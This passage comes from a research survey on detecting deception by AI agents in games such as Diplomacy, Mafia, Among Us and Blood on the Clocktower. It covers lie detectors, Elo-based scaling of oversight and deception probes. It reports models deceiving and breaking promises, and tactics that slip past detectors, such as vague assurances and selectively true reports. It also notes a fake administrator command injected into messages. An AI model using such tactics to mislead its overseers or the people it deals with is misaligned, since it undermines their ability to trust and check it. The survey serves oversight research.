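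The threat of punishment doesn't fully solve the problem either. Punishing others hurts the punisher when many players break agreements, so Sanctioning Agents that kept learning might stop punishing or start breaking agreements themselves. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was close to an equilibrium but not fully stable. They suggest that repeated games against the same opponents might help.

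The defenders in these experiments also had an easier task than most overseers. They used the same underlying model of the game as the deviators, so there was no comparable capability gap. Each agreement specified exactly which moves it allowed, and all orders became public at the end of the turn, so a defender could recognise every violation. Someone overseeing Cicero would first have to decide what it had promised in ordinary English.

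## Experiments on spotting lies in Diplomacy

Someone who negotiates with Cicero cannot see its planned moves and has to judge its promises from the conversation and the board, just as they would with a human player. Researchers have measured how well people make these judgments and whether software can do better.

### Language before a betrayal

Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, searched the messages from 249 online games for warning signs. They had no record of anyone's intentions, so they identified friends and betrayers from the orders. Two players counted as friends if they had repeatedly supported each other's units over at least three seasons. A betrayal was a friendship that ended in at least two hostile acts, such as invasions, and the betrayer was whoever attacked first. The researchers matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of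 similar length from a similar stage of a game. They compared the messages the two kinds of pair exchanged while they were still friends.

Future betrayers wrote more positive sentences than players in lasting friendships, and referred to future plans less often than their victims did. Over the whole friendship they were slightly more polite than their victims, though the difference was not significant. Just before the attack this reversed, as betrayers became less polite and victims more polite. An overseer who treated politeness as a warning sign would miss the betrayers' drop in politeness.

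A statistical model that combined such cues correctly predicted whether a friendship would end in betrayal 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. Niculae and colleagues say that it did better than the victims, but the comparison means little because they treat each act of support as proof of trust. Every victim therefore counts as fooled, even one who suspected an ally but had no better option, and the human players score at chance by construction.

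A second model tried to pick out the season just before the last friendly act. These seasons made up 14% of the data. The researchers scored the model by combining its precision, the share of its alarms that were right, with its recall, the share of real cases that it caught:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The model's F1 was 0.31. Raising an alarm every season would give an F1 of 0.25 (precision 0.14, recall 1), so the language cues helped only a little. Some false alarms were merely early, since 39% came within two seasons of the last friendly act.

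A long friendship was only moderately reassuring. Friendships of two seasons had a 35% chance of ending, and those of ten or more still had a 23% chance of ending in betrayal. Niculae and colleagues do not expect anyone to predict betrayals with high accuracy, because few betrayals would happen if they could be predicted reliably. Their models also used no information from the board, where a player can see whether an ally has moved units into position for an attack.

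### How rare lies are

Orders can show that a player broke a promise, but only the player knows whether the promise was a lie. In *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov and colleagues therefore had senders in twelve games mark whether each message was a lie, and recipients mark whether they believed it.

*Should I Trust You?* later counted 842 lies among the 17,289 messages, or 4.9%. It sorted the lies by keyword, and only 286 mentioned moves such as an attack or a retreat. An overseer might catch these by comparing promises with orders, but would have little evidence for checking false claims of friendship or invented excuses.

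Because lies are rare, even a detector with low error rates can be wrong about many of the messages it flags. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of truthful messages. Out of 10,000 messages, 490 are lies, and the detector flags 441 of them. It also flags about 476 of the 9,510 truthful messages, so only 441 of its 917 flags, or about 48%, are correct.

In general, if a share *p* of messages are lies, and the detector has recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *f*, its precision is

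*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The same detector can therefore look excellent in one experiment and poor in another.

| Messages | Share that are deceptive | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| An experiment with equal numbers of lies and truths | 50% | 95% |
| Peskov and colleagues' twelve games | 4.9% | 48% |
| A setting where one message in 200 is a lie | 0.5% | 8% |

Consultancy experiments usually have as many wrong answers as right ones, as in the first row. If an agent rarely lies, an overseer who relies on a detector tested on such an even split will spend most of their time investigating honest messages. For 90% of its flags to be correct in Peskov and colleagues' games, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%, a tenth of the rate assumed here.

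Combining evidence from several messages can help. If two messages repeat the same promise and the detector flags both, the probability of a lie rises from 48% to 94%. This assumes that the detector's errors on the two messages are independent, but wording that causes an error on one message may well cause an error on the other.

### Cicero among players who knew about it

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games with two to four human players in each and Cicero in the other seats. Humans filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The players came from online Diplomacy forums and had ten minutes to negotiate each turn. Unlike Cicero's opponents in the 2022 league, they knew they were playing against a program. As in Peskov and colleagues' games, they labelled the messages they sent and received. They also guessed which opponents were Cicero.

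Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally skilled. It also finished with more supply centres on average than humans did as each of the seven powers, from 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria to 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy.

Wongkamjan and colleagues report that people could reliably identify Cicero, because their guesses reached an average F-score of 0.81 by the end of the game. This score is weak evidence, since about two-thirds of each player's opponents were Cicero and guessing Cicero every time would also have scored about 0.8. Players who had met Cicero before did better than first-timers, which suggests they had learned something about how it plays or writes.

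The players suspected lies from Cicero about twice as often as from each other. They also admitted lying to it more often than to other humans.

| | Cicero to humans | Humans to humans | Humans to Cicero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 6,960 | 2,276 | 5,151 |
| Recipient suspected a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% | not recorded |
| Sender marked a lie | not recorded | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| Software found a broken commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

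(The shares of marked lies come from 45 lies to humans and 273 to Cicero. The researchers divide both counts by all the messages that humans sent, which gives 0.6% and 3.7%.)

The labels allow a direct test of human lie detection only for messages between humans. Senders marked 45 of these messages as lies and recipients suspected 162, but only five messages were both. The players caught 11% of the lies, and 3% of their suspicions were right. If they had chosen 162 messages at random, they would have caught three lies on average, and five or more about one time in five. The result is not clear evidence that they could detect lies better than chance.

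The players were experienced and knew that deception was part of the game. But they were also playing quickly, and a suspicion counted only if they marked it. Someone who did not believe an ally might have prepared for an attack without labelling the message as a lie.

### Suspicion and broken promises

Cicero broke far fewer commitments per message than humans did, which makes the players' suspicion of it seem misplaced. But it also sent almost twice as many messages per seat, so the difference per game was small. Cicero broke 130 commitments in 99 seats, or about 1.3 per game, while humans broke 98 in 69 seats, or about 1.4 per game.

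These figures also don't measure how often Cicero lied, since it may have broken a commitment only because its plans changed. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged Cicero's intents and could have used them to test its sincerity, but they used them to measure persuasion.

Lies and broken commitments overlapped little in the human data. Experts looked for deception in 1,611 messages. Of the 75 messages that senders had marked as lies, the experts identified only three as deceptive. They also identified as deceptive 13 messages that senders had not marked as lies. For example, France assured Germany that it would keep out of Burgundy and marked the message as true, but then moved there. France may have changed its mind after sending the message, or mislabelled it.

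Experts also checked 1,868 messages that people had received and judged 12 to be deceptive. The recipients had suspected five of those 12 and only about 15% of the other messages, so they may have had some ability to spot the kind of deception that experts could recognise, though 12 cases are weak evidence. Of the 289 messages that recipients suspected, 284 were not deceptive by the experts' standard.

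### A detector for broken commitments

To count broken commitments in all 24 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues built a program that translates each message into a formal description of the moves it mentions, then checks whether the sender's final orders include those moves. They trained the translator on hand-annotated messages.

On a sample of 4,792 messages, the program had the following results.

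| | Program found a broken commitment | Program found none |
|---|---|---|
| Experts judged the message deceptive | 20 | 8 |
| Experts did not | 19 | 4,745 |

Its precision was therefore 20/39, or 0.51, and its recall was 20/28, or 0.71. It wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the messages that the experts cleared, but about half its flags were wrong because so few messages were deceptive. The recall figure has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points because it is based on only 28 cases.

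Some errors came from the translation. In one exchange, Italy said it would retreat from Serbia if another player forced it out. The program translated this as a promise to move to Serbia, and reported a broken commitment when Italy did not move there. The program also sometimes translated short replies such as "Sure" into moves that nobody had mentioned.

The program missed other cases because it looked back only one message and considered only specific moves. It could not detect a false offer of alliance, or a betrayal that became clear only from a long conversation. If Cicero and humans phrase their promises differently, the program may also make more mistakes with one than the other, and the gap between their rates of broken commitments could partly reflect those errors.

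A language model might understand ordinary English better. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) uses one to find and classify the promises that a model playing France makes to other players. But a language model can misread messages too, so researchers would still need to check a sample of its decisions against expert labels.

### Whether Cicero's messages help it win

An agent has a reason to mislead others only if its messages affect what they do. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this in 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, they let three copies communicate and made the other four play in silence. They compared three kinds of communication, with 60 games for each:

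1. Cicero's ordinary messages.
2. Only messages about moves and other actions in the game.
3. Random messages from old games, which looked like conversation but usually had nothing to do with the current position.

The researchers then estimated how the kind of message and the country played affected the final number of supply centres. Messages about actions only, the best kind, added 0.2 centres compared with random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. In these games, Cicero did about as well with irrelevant messages as with its own.

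The experiment does not show that messages are useless against people, because copies of Cicero may be hard to influence. The 24 games with humans provide some evidence on this. The researchers counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient adopted a suggested move that was not in their plan recorded before the negotiations. Humans persuaded other humans in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded humans in 10.9% and copies of itself in 7.0%.

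Cicero changed some people's moves, but it was less persuasive than its human opponents and may have won mainly through better tactics. It is therefore a weaker test of oversight than its victories suggest, because an overseer who learned to see through its messages would have learned to resist an agent that did not depend much on deception.

### Offers that are too good to be true

*Should I Trust You?* describes a detector called CTRL-D, which combines the wording of a message with an assessment of the offer it contains. It uses Cicero's value function, the part of the program that estimates how well a player is likely to do after a given set of moves. The idea is that an offer is suspicious if it looks attractive, would hurt the recipient if the proposer broke it, and would help the proposer exploit the recipient.

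Suppose player *j* makes an offer to player *i*. Let *a*ᵢ and *a*ⱼ be the moves that each would otherwise make, and let *â*ᵢ and *â*ⱼ be the moves in the offer. The value function *u*ᵢ estimates the result for player *i*, and *u*ⱼ the result for player *j*. CTRL-D calculates three scores.

- **Bait** is what the recipient gains by accepting an honest offer: *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ).
- **Switch** is what the recipient loses if they accept and the proposer breaks the promise: *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *â*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ).
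- **Edge** is what a proposer who intends to break the promise gains if the recipient accepts: *u*ⱼ(*â*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) − *u*ⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ).

For example, Austria might urge Italy to send all its units against Turkey, promising to support the attack. Austria could instead attack Venice, where Italy had planned to leave an army at home. The possibilities might look like this, with invented values on a scale where an outright win is worth 1.

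| Italy's moves | Austria's moves | Value for Italy | Value for Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Turkey with everything | Support Italy | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Keep an army in Venice | Support Italy | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Attack Turkey with everything | Attack Venice | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Keep an army in Venice | Attack Venice | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Bait is 0.22 − 0.17 = 0.05, Switch is 0.22 − 0.08 = 0.14, and Edge is 0.20 − 0.13 = 0.07. All three are positive, so the offer has the features of a trap. But Austria would do slightly better by keeping its promise (0.21) than by attacking Venice (0.20), and none of the three scores includes this comparison. They measure how much harm a betrayal would do and how much the offer would help it succeed, which may not be enough to tell whether the proposer intends one.

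CTRL-D uses a small neural network to combine the scores with a numerical representation of the message's wording, rather than applying a fixed threshold to the scores. The training set had 344 messages with hand-annotated negotiations, including 59 lies, and another 1,500 messages annotated by software. The test set had 1,000 other messages from Peskov and colleagues' games, including 80 lies.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
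|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with hand-corrected descriptions of offers | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Peskov and colleagues' neural network | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| Language model judging messages directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Language model comparing promises with predicted moves | 0.147 | 0.065 |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. In the one false alarm, Germany promised not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre. Germany kept its word, as Austria might in the example, even though it could have made a short-term gain by breaking it.

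With so few flags, the true precision could be as low as about 75%. Lies were also more common in the sample than in the full set of games, where the rate was 4.9%. At that rate, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 92%.

The detector missed 61 of the 80 lies. For 41 of these, it had no formal description of an offer and therefore no proposed moves to evaluate. A dishonest player who knew about the detector could avoid specific promises and rely on vague assurances of friendship. An unflagged message is only slightly less likely to be a lie than the average message (3.8% versus 4.9%).

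The language model in the comparison was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When it classified messages directly, it flagged 45.5% of them as lies, including 412 that were true. Its precision was 0.095, barely better than the 0.08 expected from flagging messages at random. It often flagged a message because the promised moves differed from those Cicero predicted, although a Diplomacy player usually has several reasonable moves. A larger model might avoid this mistake, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

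The main comparison also leaves out a version of CTRL-D that uses only the wording of messages. Without one, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from Bait, Switch and Edge and how much from training on messages that players labelled as lies.

The researchers ran a second test on a much larger collection of games from Meta. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of the messages, and human reviewers confirmed 72.7% of the flags. The reviewers had no lie labels and compared promises with final orders, so some confirmed cases may have been honest changes of plan. They did not search the unflagged messages for deception, so CTRL-D's recall on these games is unknown.

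CTRL-D requires a trustworthy estimate of what each player stands to gain. In Diplomacy, Cicero can provide this estimate, and its estimates are good enough for it to beat most people. Someone overseeing a more capable agent in ordinary work would usually have to build the estimate without a comparable model, or get it from the agent whose honesty is in doubt.

### Advice during play

CTRL-D's developers hope to show its warnings to people during a game, so that they stop and think before accepting a suspicious offer. They have not yet tested this with live players. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) did test giving players advice during games, but the advice was about what to do and say, not whom to believe.

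The researchers' system, PHOLUS, runs Cicero in the background and shows the player the moves Cicero would make and the messages it would send, updating both as the conversation develops. They ran 12 games with 41 human players and filled the remaining seats with Cicero. Some of the humans were experienced, while others had never played and did not know the rules. Every turn, the system randomly assigned each player to receive advice on moves, advice on messages, both or neither.

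| | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Experienced players | 6.4% | 3.4% |

These figures understate the influence of the advice, because players sometimes rewrote a suggested message in their own words or followed only some of the suggested moves. Players gained the most supply centres on turns when they received both kinds of advice, and were at a slight disadvantage of about 0.05 centres per turn when they received none. Message advice alone was associated with worse results. Because the assignment changed every turn, the benefit of good advice could carry over into a turn without any, which makes the effects harder to separate.

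Novices seem to have benefited considerably from advice. In the five games where they received both kinds, only one novice was eliminated, and in the other four the novices finished with more centres than they started with. This is promising, but five games are too few to show that advice brings novices up to the level of experienced players.

Gu and colleagues argue that the novices did not follow the advice blindly. On average, 80% of their planned moves matched the advice at the start of a turn, and this share fell by ten percentage points by the end. The drop shows that novices sometimes departed from the advice, perhaps because of what other players had told them, but not whether they rejected the bad suggestions and kept the good ones.

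Experienced players had better grounds for rejecting some of the advice. They found it short-sighted in complicated positions, where it did not account for how allies would work together. It could recommend attacking a player they wanted as an ally. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice reflected Cicero's aims more than the player's.

In one game, Italy took Warsaw from Russia, and Russia asked why. PHOLUS suggested that Italy feign ignorance and reply that it had thought Russia was lying. Italy's player ignored this, asked Turkey for support instead and kept Warsaw. PHOLUS had proposed misleading Russia but was not trying to mislead the player it advised. A person who delegates negotiations to an agent would need to watch for both kinds of deception.

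The study has several features of a sandwiching experiment. The adviser was much stronger at tactics than the novices, who depended on it for decisions they could not easily check, and the game provided an objective result. Random assignment also lets researchers compare the same people with and without advice.

But PHOLUS gained nothing by giving bad advice, and novices could have done well by copying every move it suggested. Better results would then show only that the adviser was good. Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment had the same weakness. The experienced players in Gu and colleagues' study also competed, whereas experts in sandwiching judge the finished work.

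A closer test would give some players an adviser that secretly worked for a rival. Players would know this could happen but not whether it had happened to them. Experts who could see the adviser's plans would label its suggestions as helpful or harmful, and researchers would measure how often players accepted each kind. The players in Gu and colleagues' study already labelled the messages they sent as true or false and marked the ones they received that they thought were lies. Researchers could use the same labels to test whether an honest adviser helps people detect other players' lies and whether a dishonest one hinders them.

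## Tournaments between language models in games that reward lying

Tournaments between language models are much cheaper than experiments with people. Researchers can run thousands of games, with every model playing both deceiver and detector, to test whether models are improving faster at deceiving or at catching deception. Two studies from early 2025 reached opposite conclusions.

### Mafia ratings and general ability

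Engels and colleagues had 14 models play their version of Mafia. In each game, one model controlled all five villagers and another controlled the lone Mafia member. Each day, every surviving player spoke three times before the vote. Each model received one Elo rating for playing the villagers and another for playing the Mafia member.

The researchers compared these ratings with each model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers to the same request. Both ratings rose roughly linearly with the Arena score, but the villager rating rose faster, so the villagers gain more than the Mafia member when both sides switch to a stronger model.

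This comparison may favour the villagers. Switching to a stronger model improves five villagers, who can correct each other's mistakes, but only one Mafia member. The result could reflect the benefit of several capable overseers as much as any advantage of detection over deception.

### From ratings to success rates

To estimate an overseer's chances against a more capable agent, Engels and colleagues read the villager rating off one line at the overseer's level of general ability and the Mafia rating off the other at the agent's level. The Elo formula converts the difference between the two ratings into the overseer's probability of success.

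They also consider overseeing a strong agent in stages. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger, which then oversees the next, and so on up to the target. Every stage has to succeed, so with *n* stages the overall chance is

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ,

where *p*ⱼ is the chance of success at stage *j*. Adding stages makes each gap smaller but creates another opportunity to fail.

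Suppose that in a game the overseer's and the agent's ratings each rise by one point per point of general ability, and that the overseer leads by 200 points when the two models are equally capable. An agent with 400 more points of general ability then leads by 200 points in the game, and direct oversight succeeds 24% of the time. Splitting the gap into two stages of 200 points makes the sides evenly matched in each, so oversight succeeds 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. Three stages lower this to 21%. In Mafia, the villagers' rating rises faster with general ability than the mafia's, so later stages are easier than earlier ones and a large gap calls for more stages.

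Engels and colleagues made the same estimate for debate and two other games. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a company and another plays its monitor.

| Game | Overseer's rating as models improve | Deceiver's rating as models improve | Best estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
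| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Stays level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays almost level | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of their flaws worked, not because they hid them better. A rising deceiver rating can therefore come from ordinary competence.

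The estimate for Mafia is doubtful for two reasons. The tested models' Arena scores ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points, so a 400-point gap extends the lines beyond the data. The estimated 13.5% chance of winning is also lower than villagers would have if they ignored the discussion and voted at random. Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win in the games other than Debate, but villagers who vote at random win 47% of Mafia games that open with a night, as calculated earlier, and about 38% of games that open with a day. A very persuasive deceiver might make villagers do worse than chance, but the straight lines may also exaggerate how badly weak villagers do.

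Engels and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested only one size of Mafia game and played only single stages, although an error at one stage could affect the next. They prompted models to deceive because they could not retrain the proprietary ones. They also consider Arena scores an imperfect measure of general ability.

### The opposite result in Among Us

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) uses a text version of the video game of the same name, with five crewmates and two impostors. Crewmates move between rooms completing tasks, while the impostors, who know each other's identity, pretend to do tasks and kill crewmates when nobody else is watching. When a player reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing all the tasks or removing both impostors. The impostors win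 if they kill enough crewmates or if 50 time steps pass.

The researchers ran 2,054 games, filling the seven seats at random from 18 models. Each model had a deception rating, which started at 1,500 and changed after every game it played as an impostor:

new rating = old rating + 32 × (*S* − *E*).

*S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. *E* is the impostor's chance of winning, which the Elo formula predicts from its rating and the crewmates' average rating. An impostor with an even chance therefore gains 16 points by winning. Each model also had a similar detection rating, based on its results as a crewmate.

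Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. These models, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher deception ratings than the others, but about the same detection ratings as smaller and older models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in frontier models improves deception more than detection.

### Why the two studies disagree

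The studies may disagree partly because they tested different models. Engels and colleagues tested no reasoning models, while the Among Us result is mainly about reasoning models. Both studies could be right if general improvements help detectors more than deceivers, but training in reasoning does the opposite.

A crew can win by finishing its tasks without identifying an impostor, so the detection rating partly measures how efficiently a model completes tasks. An impostor can win by planning its movements well and killing crewmates where there are no witnesses. This kind of planning may partly explain reasoning models' high deception ratings.

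The rating method alone could produce the Among Us result. Suppose a model is 200 points better than the others in both roles, and a team is as strong as the average of its members. As one of five crewmates, the model makes its team 40 points stronger, which raises an even chance of winning to 56%. As one of two impostors, it makes its team 100 points stronger, which raises the chance to 64%. Because each player's rating depends on the team's result, the model's detection rating would settle about 40 points above average and its deception rating about 100 points above. The model would look better at deceiving even though it was equally good at both. Engels and colleagues avoided this problem by having a single model play each side.

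The Among Us paper reports another 400 games between Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and the smaller Phi-4. Llama was the better impostor and Phi-4 the better crewmate. This fits the paper's conclusion, but a comparison of two models cannot establish a trend.

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a later tournament, provides a better test because it used the same rules and ratings for every model. Ten models played 22 games, including six hidden-role games in which each team was controlled by a single model. Models were rated separately on the majority and minority sides. In Resistance, where hidden spies try to sabotage missions, the reasoning model GPT-5-mini had the highest rating on the majority side (1296) but a middling one as a spy (1076). Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, had the lowest rating on the majority side (603) and a middling one as a spy (1050).

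The rules of Resistance may favour one side, but they can't explain why the gap between deceiving and detecting runs in opposite directions for different models. The balance between the two skills therefore depends partly on the model. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, did better at detecting. Neither of the 2025 results holds as a general rule.

He and colleagues also found that some models playing villagers in Werewolf did worse than chance. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o cast about three-quarters of their daytime votes for a werewolf, but the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, did so only 16% of the time, compared with 43% for random voting. The werewolves may have talked it into voting for innocent players, or it may have misread the game. In either case, a weak overseer that listens to the agents it oversees can do worse than one that guesses at random.

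The ratings also depend on the instructions a model receives. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini study ten of its own Werewolf games and write itself a strategy guide. The guide raised its win rate as the werewolves against an unaided copy of itself from 37% to 67%. A guide it wrote from the rules alone lowered the rate to 18%. Each figure comes from 60 games, but the differences are large. Testing a model with a single prompt may seriously underestimate its skill at deception.

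### Vague answers and broken promises

A model's dialogue can show how it misleads other players, which win rates do not. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) analysed the dialogue from 1,100 games of Among Us in which Llama 3.2 played every role. Another model, Gemini, classified 91.2% of the deceptive remarks as equivocation, such as a player saying that they had been near a room but hadn't really seen what happened, and only 2.2% as outright falsehoods.

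If these figures are right, a detector that looks for false statements would miss nearly all the deception in the games. But the categories are partly a matter of judgement. Two people who sorted a sample of 50 remarks agreed 73% of the time, and Gemini agreed with the human labels 86% of the time.

Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But those games would usually have had more meetings too, and so more remarks of every kind. The type of deception didn't predict which side won. By contrast, *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites an earlier study that found stronger models deceived better in a similar game, *Hoodwinked*, mainly because they argued more persuasively. Milkowski and Weninger used only one model, so they could not have detected differences between models.

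In Diplomacy, researchers can compare what players promise with what they do. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The models' scores, which rewarded survival, supply centres and early victory, correlated fairly well with their Chatbot Arena scores (*r* = 0.65).

The researchers also tracked the promises that four models made over eight games each. The models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi K2) of their promises. Some of these broken promises were probably mistakes, since between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid and the count included promises that a model simply failed to carry out.

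| Model | Broken promises of neutrality | Broken promises of support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 71.8% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 76.0% |

The researchers suggest that models break the promises that would restrict them most. A simpler explanation is that a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, while supporting another unit requires a valid order that matches the partner's move. The rates also depend on GPT-4o, which identified the promises and classified each as kept or broken. Three runs of GPT-4o agreed on 84% of a sample of 50 messages, but runs of the same model can share errors.

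OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points when players could not send messages. When they could, its lead was only 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to attack them. If so, an agent that stays on good terms with other players may give up some of its advantage, and its score alone would understate its ability.

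### Game Arena and Blood on the Clocktower

In February 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, added Werewolf and heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em to Game Arena, their public site for matches between models. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf as of 22 January. Although the site is public, Google was announcing the success of its own models.

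Kelly presents Werewolf as a safe way to test how well a model detects manipulation and how well it manipulates others. But the leaderboard gave each model a single rating, so a high place could come from strength in either role. The poker tournament ranks language models against each other, but earlier competitions between poker programs showed that a winner can still be highly exploitable.

The most recent results come from Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which nearly every player has a special power. Some powers give good players information about the others, but this information can be false. The evil players know each other and protect their leader, the Demon, who kills someone each night. The good team wins by executing the Demon.

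For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent about $20,000 on 386 games in which one model controlled the good team and another the evil team. He self-published the results in November. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Under the Elo formula, that gap means Astra has a 92% chance of beating Opus.

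The 92% is a prediction from the ratings, and it may be based on few direct matches. With ten models, for example, 386 games would be fewer than nine per pair. The gap is large enough to suggest real progress, but Patel attributes it to a mix of coordination, long-term coherence and strategic reasoning. These abilities help both teams, so the rating does not isolate skill at deception.

In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The evil team's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good player who receives information about who might be evil. An evil teammate whose power would still work after death privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players executed the teammate, and one of them then used a power that confirmed he had been evil. This made the Demon the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

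The accusation was true, and checking it increased the good players' trust in the Demon. An overseer who judges an agent by how often its reports are correct could make the same mistake if the agent chooses what to report. Patel selected this game because it was impressive, so it is evidence that a model can carry out such a plan, but not of how often models do.

### Ratings without human players

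No people played in the Mafia, Among Us, Resistance, Diplomacy, Game Arena or Clocktower games described here, though professional poker players and a chess grandmaster commented on Game Arena's matches, and people labelled a sample of the Among Us dialogue. *RogueAI* (2026) notes that evaluations based on hidden-role games typically measure how well models deceive and detect each other. It proposes a setting in which a person tries to detect the deception instead.

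Elo ratings measure only the differences between players, so adding 500 points to every rating in a tournament would not change any predicted win rate. If GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Opus 4.6 in 92% of games, skilled human players could be 400 points above Astra, and beat it 10 times in 11, or 400 points below it. Games between models cannot show which is true, so even a very high rating is not evidence of superhuman deception.

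A model might also win by exploiting weaknesses that people don't share. The Diplomacy researchers told one player to insert a fake administrator's command into its messages, ordering the recipient to obey. Most people would probably ignore such a command, but it worked on Mistral Small 31% of the time, compared with 11% for ordinary lies.

Highly rated models also make mistakes that human opponents could exploit. In Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word and have to prove they know it without revealing it to the outsider. He et al. found that GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the word as their clue, but named it in the discussion in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively. A caught outsider could still guess the word, and did so in 63% of games where someone had named it, compared with 15% otherwise.

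Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, indirectly compare how well language models and people deceive. They gave GPT-4-Turbo transcripts of Mafia games without the players' roles, had it guess who the Mafia members were, and took lower accuracy to mean better deception. This measures how well each group hides from GPT-4-Turbo, but a person at the table might notice different clues and could ask questions.

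Golechha and Garriga-Alonso plan to add a human baseline. Adding people to an existing tournament would not require many games. If people played 100 games against a model and won about half, that would place them within about 70 Elo points of it. This estimate would apply only to players of similar skill, and it would not separate deception from everything else that helps win games. To test for superhuman deception, researchers could have the same experienced players try to catch both language models and the best human deceivers, without knowing which they faced. The researchers could then compare how often each escaped detection.

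## Reading deception from a model's internal activations during play

An overseer who only watches the game sees just an agent's words and actions. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also record its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If a model processes a lie differently from a sincere statement, a detector might find that difference in the activations even when the wording shows no sign of deception.

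### Training and scoring a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own long list of numbers, *h*. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

Training only has to find the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained probes of this kind on Phi-4, which has 40 layers and represents each token with 5,120 numbers at each layer.

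1. They took labelled pairs of texts, such as an answer that follows an instruction to pretend to be honest and one that follows an instruction to pretend to be dishonest.
2. They ran each text through Phi-4 and saved the activations of the last ten tokens after layer 20.
3. They fitted the weights on 80% of the data, so that dishonest texts received high probabilities.
4. They tested the probe on the other 20% and on different datasets, including transcripts of Among Us.

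*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues) also used contrasting instructions, along with a second training set of simple role-playing scenarios. Such instructions produce injected deception. A game can test whether a probe trained on injected deception also detects native deception.

AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks cases. An overseer also has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm, and a probe with a high AUROC can still miss most deception at that threshold. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of falsifications at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. Overseers need strict thresholds where lies are rare, as they were in Diplomacy.

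### Probes in Among Us

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested their probes on games between Phi-4 and Llama 3.3. GPT-4o-mini labelled each step for lying, meaning a false statement, and for deception, which also covers true statements and actions that aim to mislead. One probe was trained on RepEng, a set of contrasting honest and dishonest texts from outside the game. The researchers varied how much of each step they included in the input and obtained these AUROCs for deception.

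| Input to the model | Statements only | All actions |
|---|---|---|
| The action alone | 0.984 | 0.653 |
| Plus the player's written reasoning | 1.000 | 0.948 |
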